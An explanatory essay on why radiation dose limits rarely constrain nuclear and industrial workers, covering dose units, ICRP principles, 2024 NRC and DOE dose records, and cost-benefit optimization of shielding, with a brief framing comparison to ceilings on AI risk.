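# Why radiation dose limits rarely bind, and whether a ceiling on AI risk would

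## Limits, optimization and what it means for a limit to bind

A radiation dose limit is the legal maximum dose of ionizing radiation, the kind that can damage living cells, that one person may receive from regulated sources over a stated period. A nuclear worker in the United States may receive up to 5 rem a year. In 2024 the average worker with a measurable dose received 0.16 rem, about 3% of the limit, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's annual report, *Occupational Radiation Exposure at Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors and Other Facilities 2024*. More than half of the people monitored that year had no measurable dose.

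The usual explanation for the gap between actual doses and the limit is another rule, which requires operators to reduce doses below the limit as far as is reasonable. American practitioners call it ALARA, for "as low as reasonably achievable", and the international literature calls it optimization. If that rule produced the low doses, the limit itself may matter little, and anyone who wants to put a ceiling on the risk from advanced AI systems has reason to look closely at what would reduce risk below the ceiling.

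### Dose and its units

Radiation deposits energy in the body. Physicists measure the energy per kilogram of tissue as absorbed dose, in grays (Gy). Equal absorbed doses do not carry equal risk, though. Alpha particles do more biological damage than gamma rays for the same energy, and a dose to the lungs does more harm than the same dose to the skin. Effective dose corrects for both differences. Harrison, Balonov and colleagues (2021), in *The Use of Dose Quantities in Radiological Protection*, describe it as a doubly weighted average:

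E = Σ_T w_T × (Σ_R w_R × D_T,R)

Here D_T,R is the absorbed dose that radiation of type R gives to organ T, w_R is the weight for that type of radiation, and w_T is the weight for that organ. The organ weights add up to 1. Gamma rays have a weight of 1, the lungs 0.12 and the skin 0.01, so an absorbed dose of 10 milligrays of gamma rays gives an effective dose of 1.2 millisieverts (mSv) if only the lungs receive it, and 0.1 mSv if only the skin does. The international unit of effective dose is the sievert (Sv), which equals 1,000 mSv. American rules use the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

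In the British data that Harrison and colleagues present, a chest or dental X-ray delivers less than 0.1 mSv, a CT scan of the head delivers between 1 and 10 mSv, and a CT scan of the chest, abdomen and pelvis can exceed 10 mSv. The average American worker's 0.16 rem, or 1.6 mSv, falls within the range for a head scan. It would take several of the larger scans every year to reach the limit of 50 mSv. NRC's *Occupational Dose* excludes a worker's own scans and natural background radiation from the definition, so neither counts toward that limit.

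Harrison and colleagues give a nominal lifetime risk of fatal cancer of about 5% per sievert. At that rate, 1.6 mSv adds roughly one chance in 12,500, and 50 mSv adds one in 400. These figures are averages over both sexes and all ages, but exposure before the age of ten carries two to three times the cancer risk of exposure in one's thirties.

Collective dose is the sum of the doses received by everyone in a group, measured in person-rem or person-sieverts. Ten people who each receive 0.1 rem have a collective dose of one person-rem, as does one person who receives 1 rem. Planners use collective dose because individual doses can be misleading. Splitting a job among more workers lowers each worker's dose but may leave the total unchanged. A well-known misuse is to predict a number of deaths by multiplying tiny doses by huge populations. Harrison and colleagues consider such calculations uninformative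 because the uncertainties are too large.

### Three principles and who carries them out

Most national rules are based on the work of the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP), an independent charity that dates from 1928 and has no legal power. Its current general recommendations, Publication 103 of 2007, rest on three principles: justification, optimization and limitation.

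Justification means that any decision that changes people's exposure should do more good than harm. Governments or national authorities usually make this judgment because it involves more than radiation. Deciding whether to build a reactor, for example, means considering energy and money as well as cancer. In medicine, the practitioners responsible for the procedure make the judgment. ICRP asks only that the net benefit be positive, and regards finding the best alternative as beyond the job of radiation authorities. It treats a few uses, such as adding radioactive substances to toys or jewelry, as unjustified from the start unless there are exceptional circumstances.

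Optimization applies to whatever has passed that test. The likelihood of exposure, the number of people exposed and the size of their individual doses should all be kept as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA), taking economic and societal factors into account. The operator of the source does most of this work, which involves assessing the exposure, identifying options for protection, choosing the best one under the circumstances, and revisiting the choice as techniques and costs change. The regulator examines the operator's procedures and judgments but does not prescribe a particular outcome. ICRP firmly distinguishes optimization from minimization, since the best option may not have the lowest dose. It also declines to specify in advance a dose at which the effort should stop, and the lack of a stopping point is a main complaint in the NRC's 2026 proposal to remove ALARA from US rules.

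Limitation means that the total dose to any one person from regulated sources should not exceed a set maximum. The regulator sets the maximum, and the license holder must keep each worker within it. Because the limit applies to a person's total dose, a welder who works at three plants in a year still has a single limit. Justification and optimization instead apply to each source separately and cover everyone it exposes. Patients have no dose limit, because a cap could deprive them of a useful scan or treatment. ICRP also lifts the limits for informed volunteers who are saving lives in an emergency.

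| Annual limit on effective dose | ICRP | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 20 mSv, averaged over five years, with no single year above 50 mSv | 5 rem (50 mSv) |
| Members of the public | 1 mSv | 0.1 rem (1 mSv) |

Federal regulations set the American worker limit, under eCFR's *Occupational dose limits for adults*. Illinois applies the same two American figures, according to UIC's *Dose Limits*, a university summary of the state's rules.

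The two worker limits have differed since 1990, when ICRP cut its limit from 50 to 20 mSv. New analyses of Hiroshima and Nagasaki survivors had raised the estimated cancer risk per unit of dose. The NRC was rewriting its own rules at the time and kept its limit of 5 rem (50 mSv), based on its regulatory experience. In 2012 its staff proposed developing a basis for a lower limit, but the commissioners rejected the proposal.

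### The risk that remains below a limit

Radiation harms people in two ways, and a dose limit works differently for each. Large doses damage organs such as the bone marrow and the gut. These injuries, called tissue reactions, occur only above a threshold dose, so a limit set below the threshold prevents them entirely. Radiation can also cause cancer. A higher dose makes cancer more probable but not more severe, and nobody has established a dose below which the added probability is zero.

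ICRP therefore uses the linear no-threshold (LNT) model, which assumes that below about 100 mSv a year, each increase in dose raises the risk in proportion. Under this assumption, only a dose of zero adds no risk.

The evidence for a straight line is reasonably good at higher doses. Harrison and colleagues report an approximately linear relation from around 50 to 100 milligrays up to a few grays, based mostly on the atomic bomb survivors. Below that range, the line is an extrapolation. The NRC describes the difficulty as one of signal and noise. About 20% of Americans can expect to die of solid cancers in any case, and the nominal risk from 1.6 mSv would raise that by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, which no feasible study could detect. Cell repair may also make the true risk lower than the line implies. ICRP keeps the model as a prudent basis for protection. The NRC sharply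 criticizes how the industry applies it, but still found in 2026 that no alternative with scientific consensus was ready for use.

If LNT holds, a dose limit cannot mark the point where danger begins. A worker who receives 51 mSv in a year is over the American limit of 50 mSv but faces almost the same risk as one who receives 49 mSv. ICRP accepts that the model rules out any clear distinction between "safe" and "dangerous", and that society must therefore decide how much risk it will accept. When the NRC set its present worker limit in 1991, it aimed at a risk of death from radiation-induced cancer roughly equal to the risk of death in industries that involve no radiation. The limit therefore reflects a risk judged tolerable, which is not a small one. Someone who received the full 50 mSv every year for twenty years would accumulate 1 sievert, which on the nominal figure carries a 5% added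 chance of dying of cancer. Optimization exists to deal with the risk that remains within the limit.

This reasoning depends only partly on LNT. The NRC cites a 2020 analysis of low-dose studies which concluded that a threshold for cancer, if there is one, would be no higher than 1 rem. If that is right, doses between 1 and 5 rem would carry some risk whether or not a threshold exists, so a limit of 5 rem would still allow doses that carry risk. The dispute over LNT matters most at doses like the average worker's 0.16 rem, where the linear model implies a small benefit from every further cut and a threshold model might imply none.

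### From "as low as practicable" to optimization

The duty to reduce doses below the limit was introduced after the limit itself. ICRP's first recommendations, in 1928, restricted the working hours of medical staff, which ICRP now estimates would have limited their doses to about 1,000 mSv a year. Its 1934 recommendations implied a safe threshold at roughly ten times today's annual limit for workers. As long as experts believed in such a threshold, they had little reason to ask for anything beyond compliance. By 1954 that belief was weakening, as studies had found excess cancers among American radiologists and the first signs of excess leukemia had appeared among atomic bomb survivors. ICRP responded by advising that every effort be made to reduce exposures "to the lowest possible level".

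Taken literally, that advice had no stopping point short of zero, and later versions softened it. Publication 1 (1959) used "as low as practicable", and Publication 9 (1966) used "as low as readily achievable". Publication 22 (1973) introduced the familiar phrase "as low as reasonably achievable", with economic and social considerations taken into account, although its title still used "readily". The change matters because one can read "practicable" as an engineering question about what equipment and procedures allow, while "reasonably", with economic and social considerations attached, requires a judgment about whether a further reduction is worthwhile.

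Publication 26, in 1977, turned the phrase into the principle of optimization, one of three alongside justification and individual limits. It also put numbers on the risk of cancer for the first time, so that planners could weigh that risk against the cost of protection. Publication 60, which contains the 1990 recommendations, lowered the limit for workers. It also introduced the dose constraint, a planning value for a single source, set below the limit, because optimizing for a group as a whole can leave a few of its members with much of the dose. Publication 103, in 2007, kept the limits unchanged and gave optimization more prominence, applying it in the same way to planned activities, emergencies and existing exposures such as radon in homes.

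The worker limit stayed at 50 mSv from 1956 until 1990, and all the rewording from "practicable" to "optimization" took place in that period.

### When a limit binds

For policy purposes, a limit binds when moving it would change what people do. This is easily confused with whether doses are close to the limit. Dose records alone cannot establish that a limit binds, because they show only how close the doses are.

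Suppose a repair job at a plant requires 20 person-rem in total, and the limit is 5 rem per worker. A seized bolt can raise a welder's dose to two and a half times the planned amount. To keep everyone within the limit even then, the manager plans for 2 rem each and hires ten welders. No bolt seizes, and the records show ten doses of 2 rem, each 40% of the limit.

Now the regulator halves the limit to 2.5 rem. The manager has to plan for 1 rem each, and she hires twenty welders. The limit had determined the size of her crew all along, although nobody came closer to it than 3 rem. (The total is still 20 person-rem. In this case the tighter limit spreads the dose over more people and does nothing to reduce it.)

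A neighboring plant does the same job with ten welders at 2 rem each, but for different reasons. The work needs a crew of ten, jobs run to plan, and the manager has already bought all the shielding that was worth the price. When the regulator halves the limit, nothing changes at this plant, even though the two plants had identical dose records before the change.

Real sites have arrangements that could work like the first manager's margin. ORISE's *Definitions*, a glossary for the US Department of Energy's dose records, describes "administrative control levels", which are tiered doses below the legal limit, each requiring approval from a higher authority than the last. A worker who stops at the lowest tier never gets near 5 rem. But if the site chose its tiers with the legal limit in mind, a lower limit would lead it to lower the tiers and change the work. The same glossary defines ALARA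 as a process for getting doses as far below the limits as is reasonably achievable. The low doses on record could come from administrative control levels, ALARA or both.

Whether a limit binds also depends on which way it moves, and how far. Suppose a specialist crew receives 4.8 rem a year because any further shielding would be prohibitively expensive. Raising the limit to 10 rem would change nothing for them, while lowering it to 4 rem would force a change at once. Any limit binds if the regulator cuts it far enough. The average measurable dose is 0.16 rem, so a worker limit of 0.1 rem would disrupt much of the American industry. Saying that the US limit does not bind therefore means little unless we specify a change in the limit. The obvious candidate is the cut from 5 rem to an average of 2 rem, which ICRP recommended in 1990 and the NRC declined to make.

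## How recorded doses compare with the legal limits

In 2024, nobody in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's records received more than the American limit for workers of 5 rem a year. The records come from companies that hold the commission's licenses and cover 90,579 monitored people, with each person counted once even if they worked for more than one company. The highest dose was 4.453 rem, or 89% of the limit, and 57 people received more than half of the limit. If the limit had been 2 rem, about 130 people would have exceeded it.

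The figure of 130 is only a first estimate of how many people a lower limit would affect. ICRP's limit of 2 rem (20 mSv) is an average over five years, so some of the 130 could have met it by receiving less in other years. But another 777 people received between 1 and 2 rem, and a manager who plans with a margin, like the one who hired ten welders in case a bolt seized, would have had to change the work of some of them too.

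### American workers in 2024

Five kinds of license holder reported to the NRC for 2024: nuclear power plants, plants that turn uranium into reactor fuel, companies that make or distribute radioactive products, storage sites for spent fuel, and industrial radiography firms. Industrial radiographers look for hidden flaws in welds and steel parts by placing a radioactive source on one side and taking a picture through the metal. The Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons complex and many national laboratories, keeps separate records under the same 5 rem limit. The table compares the NRC's figures with those in the Department of Energy's *Occupational Radiation Exposure Report for Calendar Year 2024* (2026).

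| Group, 2024 | Monitored | With a measurable dose | Average measurable dose | Share of the 5 rem limit | Above 2 rem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All commercial license holders | 90,579 | 42,352 | 0.16 rem | 3% | 130 |
| Nuclear power plants | 81,608 | 35,720 | 0.14 rem | 3% | 17 |
| Industrial radiography | 3,158 | 2,746 | 0.50 rem | 10% | 102 |
| Makers and distributors of radioactive products | 1,588 | 1,221 | 0.19 rem | 4% | 13 |
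| Fuel plants | 6,023 | 3,267 | 0.09 rem | 2% | 0 |
| Spent fuel storage | 82 | 22 | 0.07 rem | 1% | 0 |
| Department of Energy sites | 84,969 | 16,308 | 0.057 rem | 1% | 0 |

Only the first two rows count each person once. The others count records, so a person with two records appears twice. The total of 130 also seems slightly too low. The NRC's list of individual companies includes three people at an isotope manufacturer in Idaho with doses between 3 and 4 rem, but its summary tables omit them. These three are among the 13 in the fourth row.

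Reactor workers account for 88% of the commercial records with a measurable dose, so the overall average mostly reflects their doses. Radiographers account for only 5% of those records but 20% of the collective dose, and they make up most of the people with doses above 2 rem.

Doses vary widely between reactors. In 2024, the 31 American boiling-water reactors averaged 95 person-rem each, and the 62 pressurized-water reactors averaged 32. In a boiling-water reactor, the steam that drives the turbine has passed through the core and carries some radioactivity with it. Doses also vary among boiling-water reactors. The NRC's averages for 2022 to 2024 range from 64 person-rem a year per reactor at Peach Bottom to 306 at Fermi 2. Both plants have the same legal limit, so it cannot by itself explain the difference.

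The Department of Energy's doses are lower still. Only 12 of its 84,969 records for 2024 show more than 1 rem. Over the five years from 2020 to 2024, one person exceeded 2 rem. In June 2020, a protective glove tore inside a sealed work box at Los Alamos National Laboratory, and a worker inhaled or otherwise took in plutonium-238. The resulting effective dose for the year was 3.0 rem, comfortably within the limit of 5. But there is a separate limit of 50 rem for any single organ, and the dose to the surfaces of the worker's bones was 118.5 rem. (The rules assign to the year of an accident all the dose that the material will deliver over the following fifty years.)

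A worker with a low effective dose can therefore still receive a high dose to one part of the body. Among commercial workers in 2024, the highest dose to a hand, foot or other extremity was 38.1 rem, which is 76% of the 50 rem limit for extremities. Nine workers received more than half of that limit.

### One total, four averages

Commercial workers received a collective dose of 6,816 person-rem in 2024. That averages 0.05 rem across the 133,240 reports that companies filed, or 0.11 rem across the 59,338 reports with a measurable dose. Counting each person once, rather than each report, raises these averages to 0.075 and 0.16 rem. The average dose was therefore 1% to 3% of the limit, depending on how it is calculated.

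The lower figures include many people who had little chance of exposure. Companies must monitor adults who are likely to receive more than 0.5 rem, a tenth of the limit, from sources outside the body, and anyone who enters a high-radiation area. Many also give badges to visitors and office staff. About 3,300 people reached 0.5 rem, fewer than 4% of those monitored. The Department of Energy also monitors more people than it has to, and 81% of its records for 2024 show no measurable dose. Its average over all records is 0.011 rem, a fifth of the 0.057 rem in the table.

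Double counting matters most for people who move between sites. In 2024, 22,509 people worked for two or more of the NRC's license holders, and they generated 65,170 reports, or about three each. Their average measurable dose was 0.10 rem per report. When the NRC added up each person's doses, the average rose to 0.21 rem, and the number above 2 rem rose from 7 to 18. These totals leave out any dose they received at Department of Energy sites or at facilities that only a state regulates. The totals also don't always cover a full year of exposure, since many workers wear a badge for only part of the year.

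An average dose is little help in judging whether the limit constrains anyone, because a limit affects the people with the highest doses. The average could be 0.16 rem whether nobody received more than 1 rem or hundreds of people received close to 5 rem.

### The top of the distribution

| Dose in 2024 | Commercial workers | Department of Energy records |
|---|---|---|
| None measurable | 48,227 (53%) | 68,661 (81%) |
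| Below 0.1 rem | 26,438 (29%) | 13,942 (16%) |
| 0.1 to 0.5 rem | 12,593 (14%) | 2,189 (3%) |
| 0.5 to 1 rem | 2,403 (3%) | 165 (0.2%) |
| 1 to 2 rem | 777 (0.9%) | 12 (0.01%) |
| 2 to 3 rem | 105 (0.1%) | 0 |
| 3 to 4 rem | 20 (0.02%) | 0 |
| 4 to 5 rem | 5 (0.006%) | 0 |
| Above 5 rem | 0 | 0 |

Most people with a measurable dose receive less than the average. Among commercial workers in this group, 62% received less than 0.1 rem, and a small number of much higher doses raised the average to 0.16 rem.

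Dose data like these are often described with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the dose follows a bell curve. Among commercial workers with a measurable dose, 38% received more than 0.1 rem and 2.1% received more than 1 rem. A lognormal curve fitted to those two figures has a median of 0.065 rem and an average of 0.16 rem, the same as the real average. But it predicts about 235 people above 2 rem and 27 above 5 rem, while the actual numbers were about 130 and zero. We would expect this shortfall if something were keeping the highest doses down, whether the limit itself, a site's own lower limits or ALARA.

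This is weak evidence, though, because it depends on the choice of curve. Among radiographers, 342 received between 1 and 2 rem, 77 between 2 and 3, 20 between 3 and 4, and 5 between 4 and 5. The number falls by a factor of about four with each additional rem. If that pattern continued, one or two radiographers would have exceeded the 5 rem limit, and finding none could easily be chance.

Doses also don't cluster just below the 5 rem limit, as they might if workers continued until they had used up their allowance. Nobody in the 2024 records was above 95% of the limit, though administrative control levels could explain why doses don't cluster there. Workers can still exceed the limit, and seven people in the NRC's records did so between 2014 and 2024.

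### What a recorded dose can miss

*Evaluation of occupational exposure to ionizing radiation* (2022), by the United Nations Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation (UNSCEAR), draws mainly on a survey of governments covering 2003 to 2014. It estimates that the average exposure at work worldwide is roughly the same as people's exposure to natural radiation, though some workers receive several times more. Natural radiation averages about 2.4 mSv a year worldwide, or 12% of ICRP's 20 mSv limit for workers.

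This is a higher share than American reactor workers receive, but the populations are very different because UNSCEAR includes people exposed to natural radiation, such as miners who breathe radon and aircrew who receive cosmic radiation. No portable badge can measure the full mix of particles at cruising altitude, so airlines calculate crew doses from the route, the altitude and the phase of the solar cycle.

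Countries also keep records in different ways. Some monitor only exposed workers, while others include people with no exposure. Some record every detectable dose, while others record only doses above a chosen level. If nine workers at a hospital each receive 0.1 mSv and a tenth worker receives 5 mSv, the average measurable dose is 0.59 mSv when the hospital records every dose, but 5 mSv when it records only doses above 0.2 mSv. Comparisons between countries, and even between industries, are unreliable unless the recording rules match.

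Recorded doses also contain measurement error. UNSCEAR cites international guidance that accepts a standard deviation of 30% for a single reading. One standard deviation either side of the highest American dose in 2024 would span about 3.1 to 5.8 rem, which includes the limit. An annual total is the sum of many readings, so random errors partly cancel, but a badge that consistently reads low will understate the whole year's dose. Neutron doses are harder to measure, and no existing design of personal neutron badge is accurate to within even 50% across the full range of energies that workers may encounter.

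Recorded doses fall furthest below actual doses when people do not wear their badges, because a badge left in a locker records very little radiation. The best-documented case is interventional cardiologists, who thread instruments through blood vessels while watching live X-ray images. In an International Atomic Energy Agency survey covering 56 countries, 76% said they always wore a badge. A separate study in 11 Latin American countries found that 64% wore one regularly and only 36% knew their own recorded doses. These figures are self-reported, and people may overstate their compliance.

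The recorded dose also depends on where the doctor wears the badge. A badge under a lead apron misses the radiation that reaches the head and arms, while one outside the apron overstates the dose to everything the apron covers. Wearing two badges largely solves the problem, but only 45% of the cardiologists in the 56-country survey said they always wore two.

### Groups that come near the limit

In the American data, industrial radiographers with a measurable dose averaged 0.50 rem, a tenth of the American limit and a quarter of ICRP's. About one in six of them received more than 1 rem, and all five commercial workers who received more than 4 rem were radiographers.

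Radiographers' doses are hard to keep low largely because of where they work. A company can inspect a casting in a shielded room and operate the source from outside. At the two firms licensed to work only in one fixed location, the six people with a measurable dose averaged 0.04 rem. But most radiography firms send crews to temporary job sites to inspect pipelines, tanks and other structures in place. The NRC points out that crews on oil platforms and elevated tanks have little to shield them and may not have room to move away from the source. Unlike an X-ray tube, the usual sources, iridium-192 and cobalt-60, can't be switched off, so crews depend on returning the source to its shielded container after each picture.

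Doses vary widely even among firms licensed for temporary job sites. At High Mountain Inspection Services, 66 people had a measurable dose and averaged 1.219 rem, and 18 of them exceeded 2 rem. That average is nearly ninety times the 0.014 rem averaged by 65 people at Electric Boat, a submarine builder. Three firms (High Mountain, American Piping Inspection and PROTECT) employed 81 of the 102 radiographers above 2 rem. The records do not show how many pictures each crew took or under what conditions. The firms with high doses may protect their workers less well, or they may do more of the work that is hard to shield.

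The national figures also leave out most American radiographers. Many states regulate radiography themselves under agreements with the NRC and do not have to send it dose records. The NRC estimates that these states license more than eight times as many radiography, manufacturing and waste disposal facilities as it does. If that ratio holds for radiography firms, and the missing firms have similar workforces and doses, about 900 radiographers nationwide would have received more than 2 rem in 2024. This extrapolation is crude, but the national number is probably far above 130. Cutting the limit to 2 rem would mainly affect the radiography industry.

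At nuclear power plants, most of the workers who receive high doses work at more than one site. Plants shut down periodically to refuel and make repairs, and they bring in contractors who may go on to another plant a few weeks later. People who worked at more than one site made up 43% of reactor workers with a measurable dose in 2024, but 87% of those above 1 rem. Workers at multiple sites averaged 0.20 rem, compared with 0.09 rem for those who stayed at one.

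A plant's own dose reports may not reveal how much radiation traveling workers receive across several plants. Only 63 of the travelers' individual plant records were above 1 rem, but 324 travelers exceeded that level when their doses from all plants were added together. A plant can reduce a welder's dose from its own repair, but it can't control the dose the welder receives elsewhere that year. If few people can do the job, spreading the dose among more workers requires training more of them.

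A small group of workers in isotope manufacturing receives similarly high doses. International Isotopes Idaho monitored 39 people in 2024. Their doses averaged 1.044 rem, and 18 of them received more than 1 rem.

The main concern for interventional clinicians is often the eye, which has its own limit. ICRP used to recommend a maximum of 150 mSv a year to the lens. After new evidence on cataracts, it lowered the estimated threshold for damage from 1.5 to 0.5 grays and cut the recommended limit to 20 mSv a year, averaged over five years. The American limit is still 15 rem (150 mSv). UNSCEAR warns that doses to the lens may be about as large as the annual limit. A clinician can therefore have a modest effective dose and still be close to the limit for the lens.

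Compliance is hard to check because a badge does not fit easily beside the eye. A badge worn at the collar gives a reasonable estimate of the eye dose for a doctor without protective glasses, but can greatly overstate it for one who wears them. Some exposure is unavoidable because the doctor has to stay within reach of the patient, whose body scatters X-rays toward anyone nearby. A lead screen hung from the ceiling blocks much of this scatter, but only 41% of the cardiologists in the Latin American study used one.

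In mines, the rock releases radon gas into the air miners breathe. Ventilation can dilute the gas, but nobody can remove the source while the mine is open. How close miners come to the dose limit also depends on a disputed conversion factor. Inspectors measure exposure to radon's decay products in working level months (WLM), which are then converted into an effective dose. ICRP's older factor for mines was 5 mSv per WLM, and its newer one is 12. For a miner exposed to 2 WLM in a year, the change raises the calculated dose from 10 mSv to 24 mSv, even though the air in the mine is the same. ICRP's limit is an average of 20 mSv a year. UNSCEAR reviewed the studies of lung cancer and kept its own factor, which is equivalent to about 5.7 mSv per WLM.

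The same disagreement affects dose estimates for people who work in caves, spas, water treatment plants and some ordinary buildings. Under international standards, governments should set a reference level for radon at work no higher than 1,000 becquerels per cubic meter, and employers should act when radon exceeds that level. Under typical indoor conditions, a person who spends 2,000 hours a year at 1,000 becquerels per cubic meter receives about 7 mSv by UNSCEAR's factor and about 25 mSv by ICRP's new factor for indoor workplaces. Most workers exposed to radon outside mines are not monitored, and annual doses are often recorded only for workplaces above 1,000 becquerels per cubic meter.

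## How optimization decides how much protection is enough

Optimization might explain why radiographers receive higher doses than fuel-plant workers under the same 5 rem limit. If companies buy protection until the next reduction in dose costs more than it is worth, doses will be higher where protection is more expensive.

ICRP Publication 37 (1983) turned this idea into a calculation, treating "as low as reasonably achievable" as the result of a cost-benefit analysis. The calculation also shows when a dose limit makes no difference to the answer.

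### The cost-benefit rule

The starting point is the net benefit, B, of an activity that exposes people to radiation:

B = V − (P + X + Y)

V is the gross benefit, and P is the cost of running the activity without any radiation protection. X is the cost of protection, and Y is the cost of the harm from the remaining radiation. Ahmed and Daw, in *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Radiation Protection*, use this equation for justification, which means checking whether B is positive. Optimization means finding the level of protection that makes B as large as possible.

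A thicker shield around a reactor pipe does not usually change how much electricity the plant sells or what its fuel costs. V and P therefore stay the same, and B is largest when X + Y is smallest. Under the LNT model, harm is proportional to collective dose, S, so Y = αS, where α (alpha) is the amount the decision-maker is willing to spend to avoid one person-rem.

Both X and S depend on the level of protection, w, which might be the thickness of a shield or the flow rate of a ventilation system. The rule is to choose the w that minimizes

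X(w) + αS(w)

As w increases, X rises and S falls. At the minimum the two changes cancel, so a slightly thicker shield adds exactly as much to X as it takes off αS:

dX/dw = −α × dS/dw

Rearranging gives −dX/dS = α. Protection should stop at the point where avoiding one more person-rem would cost α.

The case of a simple wall shows what determines the answer. Suppose each extra centimeter costs c and absorbs the same fraction of whatever radiation reaches it. The collective dose behind the wall is then S₀e^(−μw), where S₀ is the dose without the extra shielding and μ measures how strongly the material absorbs. Minimizing cw + αS₀e^(−μw) gives

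S₀e^(−μw) = c / (αμ)

The left side is the collective dose that remains behind the best wall. It depends on the price of shielding, how well the shielding works and the value of a person-rem. As long as the source is strong enough to justify any extra shielding, S₀ does not affect this dose. A source ten times as strong gets a thicker wall and leaves the same dose. The dose limit does not appear in the result either.

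This could partly explain radiographers' higher doses, since c is higher on an elevated pipeline than in a concrete room. Even if a radiography firm and a fuel plant value a person-rem equally, the pipeline crew receives a higher dose under the formula.

### Three layers of shielding

A manager usually has to choose among separate measures and can't adjust protection smoothly. Under the rule, each step up in protection is then worth taking if its extra cost, divided by the person-rem it saves, is no more than α.

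Suppose twenty workers are each about to receive 0.5 rem, for a total of 10 person-rem. Their manager can add up to three layers of shielding, in a fixed order.

| Layer | Added cost | Dose saved | Cost per person-rem saved | Dose left per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $10,000 | 5 person-rem | $2,000 | 0.25 rem |
| B | $12,000 | 3 person-rem | $4,000 | 0.10 rem |
| C | $15,000 | 1 person-rem | $15,000 | 0.05 rem |

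At $5,200 per person-rem, the value the NRC adopted in 2022, A and B pass the test and C fails. With both in place, each worker receives 0.1 rem, 2% of the American limit. Comparing total costs gives the same result. Without shielding, the 10 person-rem cost $52,000. With A, the shielding and the remaining dose cost $36,000. Adding B lowers the total to $32,400, and adding C raises it to $42,200. A manager who valued a person-rem at $20,000 would buy C as well, leaving each worker with 0.05 rem.

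ICRP warns that leaving an option off the list can produce the wrong answer. If a supplier sold B and C only as a package, the manager would have to pay $27,000 for 4 person-rem, or $6,750 per person-rem. That is more than the $5,200 she is willing to pay, so she would refuse and leave her workers with 0.25 rem, although B alone was worth buying.

ICRP also distinguishes this method from cost-effectiveness analysis, which finds the most protection for a fixed budget or the cheapest way to reach a fixed dose. A manager with a budget of $10,000 would stop at A, and one with a target of 0.05 rem would go on to C. In both cases, someone has decided how much protection is enough before the analysis begins.

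### When the limit has no effect

So far the calculation has ignored the dose limit. ICRP adds it as a set of inequalities, one for each exposed person: H_i(w) ≤ H_L, where H_i is the dose to person i and H_L is the limit. The standard way to handle such conditions is to give each one a multiplier, λ_i, and look for the minimum of

X(w) + αS(w) + Σ_i λ_i × (H_i(w) − H_L)

No λ_i can be negative, and at the optimum λ_i × (H_i(w) − H_L) = 0 for every person. Economists call λ_i a shadow price, the rate at which the total cost would fall if the regulator raised the limit for person i. The equation means that each person either receives exactly the limit or has a shadow price of zero. If the best level of protection leaves everyone below the limit, every shadow price is zero, and a small change in the limit changes neither the protection nor its cost.

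With a list of separate options, the result also holds for large changes in the limit. A limit only removes options from the list. If the best option on the whole list complies with the limit, it remains the best whether the regulator loosens or tightens the limit, unless the tighter limit rules it out.

In the shielding example, cutting the limit from 5 rem to 2 rem, or even to 0.1 rem, changes nothing. A limit of 0.08 rem would force the manager to buy layer C, spending $15,000 on a benefit worth $5,200, a net loss of $9,800. With a limit below 0.05 rem, even all three layers would not be enough, and she would have to spread the work over more people or abandon it.

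ICRP draws the same conclusion about its own shielding example. The designer can ignore the limit if the optimal dose rate is far below the rate that corresponds to it, but has to include the limit in the calculation if the two rates are close.

A limit can still matter when everyone's dose is below it, because it must hold for the doses workers might receive, which can be much higher than the doses they end up with. The limit constrained the manager who hired ten welders in case a bolt seized when she planned the job, so it had a positive shadow price even though the recorded doses were only 2 rem.

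The limit can also change the value of avoiding a dose. ICRP gives a fuller version of the cost of harm:

Y = αS + β Σ_j N_j f_j(H_j)

The second term covers effects that depend on individual doses, such as workers' anxiety about risk and managers' concern when someone's dose becomes a significant fraction of the limit. N_j is the number of people in group j, H_j is their average dose, f_j describes how the concern grows with dose, and β converts it into money. ICRP expects f_j to depend partly on regulations. If managers start to worry when a worker reaches half the limit, halving the limit will make them worry at a lower dose and buy more protection, even though nobody has reached the new limit. The shadow price result therefore assumes that α and β do not depend on the limit. ICRP considers the second term negligible when doses are well below the limits, so this assumption is more likely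 to hold for an average reactor worker than for a radiographer with a dose of 3 rem.

### What a person-rem is worth

The NRC gets its $5,200 by multiplying the value of a statistical life by a cancer risk coefficient. Its *Reassessment of NRC's Dollar Per Person-Rem Conversion Factor Policy* uses $9.0 million for the first and 5.8 cancer deaths per 10,000 person-rem for the second. The product is $5,220 in 2014 dollars, which the agency rounds to $5,200.

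The value of a statistical life measures what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If two million people would each pay $9 to lower their chance of dying this year by one in a million, they would together pay $18 million to save two statistical lives, or $9 million per statistical life. Economists estimate the value mostly by comparing wages in more and less dangerous jobs. The NRC averaged the figures of the Environmental Protection Agency ($8.7 million) and the Department of Transportation ($9.3 million) instead of doing its own wage study.

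Both inputs are uncertain. The 90% confidence interval for the risk coefficient runs from 2.8 to 10 deaths per 10,000 person-rem, and that range alone would put α between about $2,500 and $9,000. The NRC tells its analysts to test their results at $2,600 and $7,800.

The NRC's first value was largely a compromise. At hearings in the 1970s on routine releases from reactors, participants cited studies with values from $10 to $980 per person-rem. The commissioners found no consensus and in 1975 adopted an interim value of $1,000. In 1995 the NRC multiplied its $3 million value for a statistical life by a risk coefficient of 7.3 per 10,000 and rounded the result down to $2,000. The new value covered only health, whereas the NRC explained that the $1,000 had come to cover damage to property outside the plant as well.

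Inflation accounts for most of the increase since 1975. The original $1,000 was worth about $4,400 in 2014 dollars. The NRC now adjusts its value for inflation and income each year, but the regulations for reactor waste systems still contained the unadjusted interim $1,000 in 2022.

The choice of value matters a great deal in the shielding example:

| Value of a person-rem | Layers worth buying | Dose per worker | Share of the 5 rem limit |
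|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | None | 0.5 rem | 10% |
| $2,600 | A | 0.25 rem | 5% |
| $5,200 | A and B | 0.1 rem | 2% |
| $7,800 | A and B | 0.1 rem | 2% |
| $20,000 | A, B and C | 0.05 rem | 1% |

The dose varies tenfold while the limit stays the same and never affects the choice. Anyone who wanted to change these workers' doses would do better to argue about α than about the limit.

Some people object to putting a price on health. ICRP replies that society has finite resources, so every safety decision puts a value on health, whether or not anyone writes it down. A manager who refuses C has decided that a person-rem is worth less than $15,000. At the NRC's risk coefficient, that means valuing a statistical life at less than about $26 million.

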